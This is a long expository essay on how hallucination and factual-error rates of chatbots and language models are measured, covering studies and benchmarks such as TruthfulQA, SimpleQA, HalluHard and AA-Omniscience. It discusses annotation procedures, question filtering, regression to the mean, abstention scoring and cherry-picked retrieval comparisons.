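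Measuring low error rates requires large samples. To measure a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, a researcher needs roughly 1,500 independent responses, and more if the responses come in clusters. Adding conversations usually helps more than lengthening existing ones.

### Other measurements of BART

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations*, also measured errors in BART's replies to Wizard of Wikipedia conversations. In a pilot study, three experts labelled 200 responses and judged 51% to be hallucinations. This figure includes the 27% they classed as irrelevant, such as a history of football in reply to a question about how many teams play in the NFL. They called the other 24% non-factual, such as a response that dated *Jane Eyre* to 1891 instead of 1847.

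The 24% figure is closer to an error rate in the sense used here, but it should exclude the 3.5% for statements that were merely ambiguous and include the 6.5% in which BART confused similar things. Sun's team put these confusions in the irrelevant group, but their example calls Leonardo DiCaprio a classical composer born in Rome in the 15th century, which is plainly false.

In another test later in the paper, Sun and colleagues had three experts use Google to check whether responses were factually correct. BART's average score for factuality was 0.76 on topics from the training conversations and 0.82 on unseen topics, which suggests error rates of 24% and 18%. With only 100 responses in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

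| | Shuster and colleagues | Komeili and colleagues | Sun and colleagues, pilot | Sun and colleagues, later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Wizard of Wikipedia, unseen topics | live chats about a character's interest | Wizard of Wikipedia, various topics | Wizard of Wikipedia, unseen topics |
| Responses | 100 | 764 | 200 | 100 |
| Annotators | researchers from the lab | crowdworkers, while chatting | three experts | three experts |
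| Evidence | human reply and its source passage | none provided | not stated | Google |
| Share with a factual error | 68.2% | 7.1% | 24% | 18% |

The later test by Sun's team makes it less convincing to conclude from the two Facebook studies that crowdworkers miss errors which better-informed annotators catch. In that test, experts who also had evidence judged replies on unseen topics from the same collection, but found errors in 18% of them rather than 68%.

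The cause could be the wording of the question. An annotator asked about "an admixture of ideas" may flag a reply that someone checking individual facts would pass. Shuster's annotators may also have marked claims as errors because the claims weren't in the passage in front of them, whereas someone with Google could have found support elsewhere. The models also differed, since each team trained its own and chose its own generation settings.

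These comparisons can't isolate the cause because too much changes at once. A cheap experiment could separate some of the explanations by giving the same 100 responses to crowdworkers and lab researchers, and showing the source passage to half of each group. The model and conversations would be constant, so any remaining differences would come from the annotators or the evidence. Until someone does this, the 68% hallucination rate for BART-Large applies only to Shuster's procedure and shouldn't be compared with another model's rate from a different procedure.

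### Counting unsupported statements

A study can also get a high rate by defining hallucination as text that a particular document doesn't support. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) examined replies that people had written for Wizard of Wikipedia with a short passage to draw on. They counted a reply as a hallucination if its correctness could not be fully verified from that passage, "even if it is true in the real world".

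Two linguists labelled 200 of these human replies and found 19.7% entirely hallucinated and another 42.3% partly hallucinated, for a total of 62%. When crowdworkers labelled 4,000 replies, the total was 74.4%. Two other collections of human conversations had similar rates.

Under Dziri's definition, a hallucination can be true. About half of the hallucinations people wrote in Wizard of Wikipedia were opinions, feelings or personal experiences. In another conversation from the collection, someone says that their grandfather heard Elvis Presley sing "Hound Dog" live in Memphis. This may well be true, but it counts as a hallucination because no encyclopedia passage supports it. In Sun and colleagues' test with Google, the experts' scores suggest that only 2% to 5% of human replies contained factual errors.

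The linguists agreed very closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. This measure of agreement allows for chance and has a maximum of 1. High agreement shows that annotators are applying a definition consistently, but the definition need not be about whether a claim is false. Annotators could agree just as closely on whether a passage mentions someone's grandfather.

The human replies also provide a useful baseline. Dziri and colleagues found hallucinations in 81.2% of the replies from GPT-2, which had the same kind of passage to work from but departed from it more often than people did, by 19 percentage points. Without the human figure, a reader might think that GPT-2 was almost always making things up.

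### A low error rate from saying little

A chatbot can keep its error rate down by avoiding facts. In the BlenderBot 3 paper, Shuster and colleagues used Komeili's procedure to have crowdworkers label conversations with several chatbots, with 100 conversations and roughly 800 turns for each chatbot. The crowdworkers recorded separately whether each turn was factually incorrect and whether it was knowledgeable. Of these chatbots, only BlenderBot 1 works without retrieval.

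| Chatbot | Incorrect turns | Knowledgeable turns | Incorrect turns per 100 knowledgeable turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | 5.1% | 14.7% | 35 |
| BlenderBot 2 | 3.1% | 22.9% | 14 |
| BlenderBot 3, 3 billion weights | 3.3% | 46.3% | 7 |
| BlenderBot 3, 175 billion weights | 2.1% | 46.4% | 4.5 |

Per turn, BlenderBot 1 was incorrect 2.4 times as often as the largest BlenderBot 3. Per knowledgeable turn, it was incorrect about 7.7 times as often. Shuster's team explain that BlenderBot 1 tends to make engaging statements instead of mentioning facts. A remark like "I love dogs, do you have any?" adds a turn with no risk of a factual error.

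The choice of denominator can change how the chatbots rank. BlenderBot 2 makes slightly fewer errors per turn than the small BlenderBot 3, a difference of only one or two turns, but it makes nearly twice as many errors per knowledgeable turn.

The last column of the table is a ratio, not the share of knowledgeable turns that contain an error. A turn that contains both a correct fact and a false one can be labeled both knowledgeable and incorrect, but an incorrect turn need not be knowledgeable. In the 2021 study by Shuster and colleagues, 68.2% of BART-Large's responses contained a hallucination and 34.1% contained some correct knowledge. These figures add up to 102.3%, so some responses almost certainly got both labels.

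A better denominator would be all turns that state a fact, correctly or not. The published figures allow an estimate if every such turn was labelled knowledgeable, incorrect or both. If no turn got both labels, BlenderBot 1 was incorrect in 5.1 out of every 19.8 factual turns, or 26%. If every incorrect turn was also labelled knowledgeable, the figure is 35%. For the largest BlenderBot 3, the same calculation gives 4.3% to 4.5%. BlenderBot 1's error rate is therefore roughly six to eight times as high, however many turns got both labels.

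These estimates depend on few errors, about 41 for BlenderBot 1 and 17 for the largest BlenderBot 3. If the turns were independent, the gap in errors per turn would be 3.2 standard errors, too large to plausibly be due to chance. If clustering doubled the standard error, the gap would be only 1.6 standard errors, and chance could explain it. The crowdworkers labelled errors while chatting, so they probably missed some with every chatbot. They may have missed more with the chatbots that stated more facts, since there was more to check.

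### HalluHard

Recent models write long answers full of specific claims, so labelling by hand takes much longer than it did with BART-Large. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) automated most of the procedure. They prepared 950 starting questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the tested model answered, another language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, one at a time, for a total of three turns. The researchers instructed the tested model to cite a source for each factual claim.

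The automated annotator, built on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, splits the answers into claims with their citations. For each claim, it searches the web and opens the full text of likely sources, including PDFs, until it has enough evidence or has made five rounds of searches. It then checks whether the cited source exists as described and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. This definition is broader than false statements about the world, because it also includes true claims with faulty citations.

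To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 starting questions in each subject except programming and checked up to five randomly chosen claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per model and subject. For programming, they used all 200 questions and counted whole responses rather than individual claims, because a function that looks invented may have been defined elsewhere in the same code. The table gives results for five of the models without web search.

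| Model | Legal cases (claims) | Research papers (claims) | Medical guidelines (claims) | Programming (responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 55.7% | 88.6% | 88.1% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |

All of these models came out between August and December 2025, and companies have released much stronger ones since. Rates were falling even over those months. Without thinking, GPT-5 had an average rate of 71.8% across the four subjects, and its successor GPT-5.2 had 58.8%. Randomness in generation made little difference. Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% with randomness set to zero and 59.6% at a higher setting.

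These averages combine rates per claim, such as Opus 4.5's 44.8% on legal cases, with a rate per response, its 25.7% on programming. If an answer contains five legal claims and each independently has a 44.8% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 95%. In comparable units, Opus 4.5 did far better on programming than on law, by more than the difference between 44.8% and 25.7% suggests.

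For research papers, Fan and colleagues also report that the citation itself failed for 38.6% of claims by Opus 4.5 and 28.1% by GPT-5.2 with thinking. Subtracting these from the overall rates leaves about 45% and 47% of claims where the model cited a real source that didn't fully support what it wrote. Some of those claims may be true. Even a failed citation can be a minor error. In one case, the annotator rejected a real article because the model gave its last page as 644 instead of 645.

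Abstentions don't count as hallucinations, and they drop out of the denominator because the annotator skips expressions of uncertainty when it extracts claims. The annotator also sets aside claims whose sources it can't open for technical reasons. As a result, the number of claims varies. On legal cases, Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was 46.2% at low reasoning effort and 44.8% at high effort, but it made more claims at high effort, and the number of failed claims among those checked rose from about 1.8 to 2.2 per answer.

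#### Later turns

Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, because the same wrong references often reappear. Depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers about research papers appeared again later. Shuster's procedure could not have detected this effect because people had written the earlier turns.

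However, later questions also differ from earlier ones. A follow-up usually asks for more detail, and details are harder to get right. In programming, where conversations tend to narrow from "build X" to "fix this function", the error rate fell in later turns. To test whether earlier errors or harder questions explain a rising rate, researchers could replace the model's earlier errors with correct statements and ask the same follow-up questions. If the rate still rose, harder questions would be the more likely cause.

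#### How accurate is the automated annotator?

Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, which took around ten hours. At that speed, checking one model's 300 answers on the subject would take about 300 hours. The automated annotator agreed with the students' consensus on 97.0% of citations and on 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% of citations and 92.5% of decisions about support.

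The 87.9% agreement is less impressive than it looks. For Opus 4.5 without search, 83.9% of claims about research papers failed the support check. If claims in the ten answers failed at a similar rate, an annotator that failed every claim would have agreed with the students about 84% of the time. A measure like Fleiss' kappa, which allows for chance agreement, would have been more informative. The claims also came from only ten answers, so they are clustered.

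A person checked 100 randomly chosen verdicts by GPT-5-mini on legal claims, and agreed with 94% of those about citations and 86% of those about support. If 14% of the verdicts on Opus 4.5's legal claims were wrong, all in the same direction, its true hallucination rate could be as low as 31% or as high as 59%. The published examples include mistakes in both directions, which would partly cancel out. The mistakes would matter more when comparing two models only a few points apart, especially if GPT-5-mini is more lenient towards models from its own family.

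Fan and colleagues chose difficult subjects because models had become too good at the older tests. They report that GPT-5 models without web browsing had a hallucination rate of around 1% on LongFact, which tests long answers about well-documented topics.

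## Test questions chosen because models fail them

Other researchers put each candidate question to a model and keep it only if the model gets it wrong, whereas Fan and colleagues chose difficult subjects. Questions kept this way are lemon-picked, as the example of BlenderBot's Italian footballer was. A test set can contain thousands of them, and researchers then calculate an error rate over the whole set.

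Unlike a single picked example, this rate has a denominator, but people who use the model ask other questions too. Let h be the share of everyday questions that resemble the ones in the set. Then:

error rate in everyday use = h × error rate on questions like those in the set + (1 − h) × error rate on all other questions

If a model's error rate on the selected questions is 44%, questions like these add 0.44 percentage points to its everyday error rate when they make up 1% of everyday questions, and 8.8 points when they make up 20%. Researchers who select questions for difficulty usually measure neither this share nor the error rate on other questions, so the everyday rate can't be calculated from their results.

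A low hallucination rate on a hard set is more useful than a high one, because the everyday rate is presumably even lower. If the rate on the hard set is high, the everyday rate could be high or low.

### TruthfulQA and its target model

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether models repeat popular misconceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while a smaller version said that the mirror will shatter into a million pieces.

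The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer falsely and tested them several times on the largest GPT-3 model with sampling on. They dropped the questions that the model consistently answered correctly, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They used this experience to write 380 more that they expected people and models to get wrong, but did not test these on GPT-3 first.

Filtering the questions with only one model put that model at a disadvantage. Lin and colleagues gave each answer a truth score from 0 to 1 and published averages for the full set and for the unfiltered questions. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

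| Model | All 817 questions | 380 unfiltered questions | 437 filtered questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 0.209 | 0.284 | 0.144 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion weights | 0.236 | 0.258 | 0.217 |
| GPT-3, 350 million weights | 0.330 | 0.378 | 0.288 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 0.261 | 0.287 | 0.238 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights, "helpful" prompt | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.578 |

GPT-J is similar to GPT-3 but was trained on different data. It did as well as the largest GPT-3 on the unfiltered questions. Its lead on the full set comes almost entirely from the questions that were kept because GPT-3 had failed them.

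The filter also depended on the prompt Lin and colleagues used, which was a standard question-and-answer prompt. When they gave the same GPT-3 model a prompt about a professor who ignores common myths and says "I have no comment" unless certain, it did nearly as well on the filtered questions as on the others. So the 437 filtered questions are hard for one model with one prompt, and only somewhat harder than the rest for most other combinations of model and prompt in the table.

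The study's best-known finding is that larger models were less truthful, but the filter could have produced this result because it selected against the largest GPT-3. Part of the pattern does depend on the filter. The largest GPT-3 scored below the second largest over all 817 questions but slightly above it on the unfiltered ones, though both gaps are small enough to be chance. The broader trend remains without the filter, since the smallest GPT-3 still did best on the unfiltered questions. The GPT-J family, which was not used in the filtering, shows a similar decline in truthfulness with size.

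Lin and colleagues also turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, for instance asking where chocolate chip cookies originated instead of fortune cookies. Larger models did better on these trivia questions. This suggests that the misconceptions caused the original errors, rather than odd phrasing that happened to trip up GPT-3. The researchers still warn that their questions did not come from a deployed system and may over- or underestimate how truthful one would be.

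### SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one undisputed answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The people OpenAI hired to write the questions looked at four answers to each one from OpenAI models, and kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the work, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4.

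This filter can let through questions that GPT-4 usually answers correctly, though none that it always gets right. If each answer to a question has a 20% chance of being wrong, the question passes with a probability of 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. If the chance of a wrong answer is only 5%, the question still passes 19% of the time.

Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models to check whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and GPT-4o got 38.2%, so the questions were hard for both. But the comparison may still have been unfair, because the filter removed questions that GPT-4 answered reliably and kept any that only Claude answered reliably. GPT-4o might have led by more on an unfiltered set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right on 44.5% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 38% for GPT-4o, and the filter may have contributed to that lead.

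Choosing questions because a model fails them also raises the share with wrong answer keys, since a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose that 2% of candidate questions have a wrong key and the model errs on 20% of the rest. If researchers keep only the questions the model appears to fail, about 9% of those will have a wrong key. For SimpleQA, OpenAI reduced this problem by having a second trainer answer each question independently and keeping only the questions on which both trainers agreed. A third trainer then answered 1,000 of these questions, and from the disagreements Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty. For one question, Wikipedia and history.com gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

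### Why researchers want hard questions

Researchers select hard questions mainly because it takes a very large sample of easy ones to separate good models. Suppose one model errs on 1% of everyday questions and another on 0.5%. A researcher would need to ask each model about 4,700 random questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If their error rates on a hard set are 40% and 20%, about 80 questions each are enough. But the hard set ranks the models correctly for everyday use only if the model that does better on hard questions also does better on ordinary ones.

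Removing questions that every model answers correctly doesn't change the ranking on a test. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, dropped 30 of the 70 problems from a physics test it uses because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both also solved the 30 dropped problems, they would score 84% and 78% on the full test. Astra would lead by the same number of problems on both versions, but a reader who saw only the scores on the 40 would think both models weaker at physics and further apart.

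Hard questions also produce enough wrong answers for researchers to study how a model's confidence relates to its accuracy. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer and found that all of them were overconfident. They then asked each question 100 times and found that answers a model gave more often were more likely to be correct. For OpenAI's o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its accuracy.

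Easy questions may still separate models. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports a top score of 92.4%, by a model from a rival company. Researchers can tell good models apart on easy questions, but they have to ask each question many more times to detect small error rates.

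### What SimpleQA Verified changed

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) reduced SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. The original had many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The researchers allowed only one question per source page, removed questions that closely resembled one another, and balanced the topics and types of answer. They also removed 809 questions whose sources included websites that had restricted AI companies' use of their content. That step was unrelated to errors in SimpleQA, but it could affect which subjects remain.

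They then compared sources, correcting some answers and removing questions with more than one defensible answer. They also added an acceptable range for many numerical questions. For example, the original answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 was 8,282, and the original grader marked 8,333 as wrong. The new version accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

This cleaning raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to 58.4 out of 100. Haas and colleagues then removed the 73 questions that three older models had all answered correctly, to leave developers more room for improvement, and the same model's score fell to 55.6. Judging by the size of the fall, the model had answered about 71 of those 73 questions correctly.

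The three older models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Haas and colleagues had also used them earlier to choose among similar questions, preferring ones that all three got wrong. Using models from three companies is fairer than using only OpenAI's, but it still puts those models and closely related ones at a disadvantage. Compared with the original SimpleQA, GPT-4o's score fell by 3.5 points, Claude Opus 4's by 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4's by 4.4. The score of o4-mini, an OpenAI model not used for filtering, rose by 2.9.

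These four changes were the only statistically significant ones among 13 models. They fit the idea that the selection favoured models unlike the three used for filtering. However, balancing the topics could have had a similar effect, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the successor to one of the three, lost only 1.4 points. Haas and colleagues explain that the average score hardly moved because cleaning made the set easier and selection made it harder, but they don't say why particular models gained or lost.

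### Regression to the mean

When a model is retested on questions it failed once, it will, on average, make fewer errors. Suppose that half of all questions never cause an error and the other half cause one 20% of the time. A researcher runs every question once, finds errors on 10% of them and collects those questions into a test set. The model's error rate on this set starts at 100% because the set contains only questions it failed. If the researcher runs the same model on the set again, the rate will be about 20%, because every question in the set comes from the half that causes errors 20% of the time. The researcher could report an 80% reduction in errors without having changed the model.

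Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A failure is partly due to a difficult prompt and partly due to bad luck in sampling, and only the difficulty carries over to the second run. If p is the chance that a given prompt causes an error, the expected error rate on the second run is:

average of p² over all prompts / average of p over all prompts

In the example, this is 0.02 / 0.10, or 20%. If every prompt had the same 10% chance of failing, the rate would fall to 10%. It would stay at 100% if each prompt either always failed or never did, as happens when a model gives the same answer every time.

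Lin and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of this mistake by generating new answers after choosing the questions. GPT-3's low score on the filtered questions comes from those new answers. Rerunning the old model this way gives a fair baseline for measuring its later versions, but it doesn't make comparisons with other models fair.

The same problem would affect a company that tested its new model on prompts where users had flagged an error in the old one. Comparing the new model's results with the original failures would be badly misleading. Suppose the company instead reruns the old model, which now errs on 20% of the flagged prompts. Suppose also that the two models are equally reliable overall. Each errs 20% of the time on half of all prompts and never on the rest, but their weak halves are unrelated. Half of the flagged prompts then fall in the new model's weak half, so it errs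 on 10% of them.

The company could truthfully announce that errors on flagged prompts had halved, even though users would encounter as many errors as before. If it had instead collected prompts for which users flagged the new model's answers, the old model would have appeared to make half as many errors as the new one. To find out whether users encounter fewer errors, it would need to compare both models on a random sample of prompts. The flagged prompts are still useful for checking whether particular faults have gone away.

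### GPT-5 on easy and hard questions

The choice of questions can change a model's error rate far more than most improvements to the model do. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 with thinking on and browsing off, the hallucination rate was 1.1% on LongFact's questions about concepts, 1.4% on its questions about objects, and 3.7% on FActScore, which asks for biographies. On SimpleQA Verified, also without search, GPT-5 attempted 94.6% of the questions and answered 50.9% correctly, so it got about 44% wrong. That is about 40 times its rate on LongFact concepts and 12 times its rate on FActScore.

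Part of the gap arises because LongFact and FActScore count individual claims in long answers, where the model chooses which claims to make. In a biography of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, it can leave out his birthday, whereas a question in SimpleQA Verified requires the day, month and year of his birth.

OpenAI's results also show that a test with low error rates can still distinguish between models. Across the seven models it compared, the error rate on FActScore ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%.

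Scores still differ widely when both tests consist of short questions. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested GPT-5-mini without search on 783 questions about facts tied to a date, and the model answered 52.3% correctly. On SimpleQA Verified, it answered 17.3% correctly. Kale kept only questions whose answer appeared in the first one or two Google results, which probably favoured well-documented facts. GPT-5-mini also declined to answer about 60% of the SimpleQA Verified questions, so its low accuracy there reflects unanswered questions as well as wrong answers.

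Wei and colleagues left open whether models that are good at short answers also write accurate long ones. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models for the same facts separately and as part of more complex queries, and found systematic differences between the answers. A model might give Einstein's birth date correctly when asked directly but get it wrong when writing about his life. In the longer answers, correct facts tended to follow correct ones, and errors to follow errors. A model's error rate on short questions is therefore not enough to predict its error rate in conversation, even about the same facts.

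### How to score an abstention

Models have many opportunities to abstain on hard questions, so scores depend heavily on how abstentions are counted. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as true. A model that always gave this answer would score 100% for truthfulness, so Lin and colleagues also measured whether answers were informative. With the helpful prompt, 58% of GPT-3's answers were true, but only 21% were both true and informative. A person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures.

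SimpleQA has three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Wei and colleagues combine them into an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It simplifies to:

F = 2 × correct answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

The F-score rewards guesses even when they are probably wrong. One more guess raises it, on average, if the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o's F-score was 38.4%, so it would gain from any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues, who credit Adam Kalai with noticing the problem, suggest an alternative that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −p for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above p/(1 + p), which is 50% for p = 1 and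 90% for p = 9.

The table applies both methods to four models' results on SimpleQA. The last column uses p = 1, so each score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
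| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2 | −14.5 |

GPT-4o is far ahead of Claude 3 Haiku by F-score, but it comes last when wrong answers are penalized. Which score is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Someone who checks every answer might prefer GPT-4o, since a wrong guess wastes only the time it takes to check. For someone who acts on the answers without checking, a model that answers almost no questions could be safer.

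### AA-Omniscience and the models of late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that Artificial Analysis developed with this problem in mind. It began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers tried them on models from many companies to make sure the questions were hard enough. Models take the test without search tools and are told that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer.

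The main score, which ranges from −100 to 100, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The test also has a "hallucination rate" with an unusual denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it doesn't answer correctly, so it measures the model's tendency to bluff. Multiplying this rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions answered wrongly. A model with 68.4% accuracy and a 70% hallucination rate answers 0.70 × 31.6%, or about 22%, of the questions wrongly.

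Claude Haiku 4.5 had a much lower hallucination rate, 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 26% of the remaining 84%, which is also about 22% of all the questions. The two models therefore gave about the same number of wrong answers, although the other model's hallucination rate was nearly three times as high. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49% of them wrongly.

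This definition is useful for test sets that keep getting harder. Suppose the model with 68.4% accuracy was asked 1,000 questions and the researchers remove 200 that it got right. Its accuracy falls to 60.5%, and the share of questions it answers wrongly rises from 22% to 28%. Its hallucination rate is still 70%, because that rate excludes correct answers. The rate does change if the remaining questions lead the model to guess more or less often.

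When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it announced that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly "when given a difficult question". That qualifier is essential, because the company had chosen the questions for their difficulty. Claude Opus 4.1 had the top score at the time, 4.8.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Models score about two points lower on average than on the previous version. Even so, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a score of 48, a large improvement in less than a year. A score of 48 means it answered at least 48% of the questions correctly and at most 26% wrongly. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The company keeps them private, which makes it harder for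 developers to train on them.

The best models still fail many questions on other hard tests of knowledge. On the knowledge half of HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 very difficult questions, Artificial Analysis found that Opus 5.5 answered 58% correctly and GPT-6 Astra 50%. These figures don't separate wrong answers from abstentions, so they don't measure how often the models hallucinated.

Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon as having the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Argon evidently abstains on most questions it can't answer. Its overall score was no higher than Opus 5.5's 48, so it answered at most about half of the questions correctly. It therefore gave wrong answers to between 2% and 4% of the questions, and failed to give a full answer to roughly half or more.

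Journalists can easily misread such a figure. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) reports that Carbon hallucinates 4.2% of the time, which is close to the figure Artificial Analysis lists for Argon. Voss also implies that the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If so, a 4.2% hallucination rate means that it answered at most 2.3% of all the questions wrongly. Estimating how often the model hallucinates in everyday use also requires knowing how often people ask it something it can't answer. If that happened with 2% of everyday questions, and the model answered 4.2% of those wrongly, as on the test, it would give a wrong answer to fewer than one everyday question in a thousand.

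## Paired examples with and without retrieval

Papers on retrieval often illustrate its benefits with a paired example, in which two models receive the same messages and only the one without retrieval invents an answer. Such a pair is lemon-picked for the model without retrieval and cherry-picked for the model with it.

BlenderBot made up facts about Wojciech Zaremba and Amon Tobin. Roller and colleagues also built a chatbot of similar size that could read Wikipedia, and it correctly identified Zaremba as an AI researcher born in Poland and Tobin as a Brazilian electronic musician.

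The second chatbot works in four steps. A classifier decides whether the message requires knowledge. If it does, a keyword index finds candidate sentences in Wikipedia, and a separate network ranks them and selects one. The chatbot then writes its reply with that sentence added to the conversation. Questions about Zaremba and Tobin suit this method because a keyword index gives rare words the most weight, and both surnames are rare.

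The pair shows that retrieval can fix these two errors and that a chatbot can avoid them without being much larger, but it doesn't show how often retrieval helps. Roller and colleagues claim only that "anecdotally one can find cases" where the chatbot that reads Wikipedia uses knowledge the other lacks.

Roller and colleagues' own preference tests did not favour retrieval. Human judges compared conversations and chose the more engaging speaker. The chatbot without retrieval beat Google's Meena in 75% of comparisons, and the one with retrieval did so in 61%. Compared with people talking to each other, the two chatbots won 49% and 47% of the time. Roller and colleagues suggest that the test conversations rarely required deeper knowledge, and that the chatbot with retrieval sometimes used knowledge unnecessarily or incorrectly. An engaging reply can be false, so these results don't contradict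 the pair of examples. But a reader who saw only that pair would probably have expected retrieval to win.

### Replaying one model's conversation to another

Komeili and colleagues print four cherry-picked pairs of conversations. The researchers chatted with their search model about the Vesper Martini, recent television shows, a pizza place in Princeton and the machine-learning researcher Vladimir Vapnik. They sent the same messages to BART-Large without search. The search model listed the cocktail's ingredients and gave the pizza place's correct address and phone number. According to the captions, BART-Large failed to match the search model's pizza recommendation and hallucinated in the other three conversations.

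The search model writes a search query from the conversation, sends it to Bing, and reads the first 256 tokens of each of five pages. It then writes a reply that can draw on all five. This gives it an advantage that more training on old text could not. One of the shows it described, *The Underground Railroad*, came out in 2021, after BART-Large's pretraining, so the best BART-Large could have done without retrieval was to abstain.

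Replaying a person's messages to a model without search can put that model at a disadvantage, because the later messages respond to what the search model wrote. Suppose someone asks for a pizza place, gets a name from the search model and then asks for its phone number. In the replay, the model without search receives the second question even if its own first reply named no restaurant. It then has to make up a number or say that it's unclear which restaurant the person means. A replay can also help the model without search, for instance if the person repeats a fact that the search model supplied. Only the first replies are a fair comparison, because the two models are responding to different conversations after that.

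Shuster and colleagues had every model continue a conversation between two people. In one conversation, the last speaker asks for a favourite Elvis Presley song. BART-Large chose "Love Me Do" and dated it to 1999, but that is a Beatles song from 1962. A version with retrieval chose "Heartbreak Hotel" and correctly dated it to 1956.

Even a fair pair can mislead readers about the model that appears to get it right. In the Thierry Henry conversation, one of the retrieval systems gave the correct birth year but added that Henry currently managed Monaco. He had that job when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made but had since left it. The claim was false, though it probably came from the retrieved text.

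### Selecting for a difference

Someone who chooses a pair because one model is wrong and the other right has selected it for the difference it is supposed to demonstrate. Let a be the error rate without retrieval and b the rate with it. If the two models' errors are independent, then:

share of messages on which only the model without retrieval errs = a × (1 − b)

share of messages on which only the model with retrieval errs = (1 − a) × b

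The table applies this to the error rates from two studies and to a made-up case in which retrieval makes no difference.

| Error rate without retrieval | Error rate with retrieval | Only the model without retrieval errs | Only the model with retrieval errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.2% | 7.9% | 62.8% | 2.5% |
| 7.1% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

In the last case, someone who tried 100 messages would still have a 99% chance of finding a pair in which the answer with retrieval looks better, and the same chance of finding one in which it looks worse. Someone could therefore find a pair that favors retrieval whether retrieval is very useful or useless.

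Counting the pairs in both directions would give the difference between the two models' error rates. That difference equals the share in the third column minus the share in the fourth, even if the errors aren't independent, because messages on which both models err, or neither does, don't affect it.

The four pairs from Komeili and colleagues might contain more information than this, depending on how they chose them. If they picked four conversations because the search model did well, and then printed whatever BART-Large replied, four failures out of four would put BART-Large's failure rate in such conversations above 47%, at 95% confidence. But if they discarded conversations in which BART-Large also did well, the four failures provide no information about that rate. Komeili and colleagues label the conversations cherry-picked but don't specify which they did.

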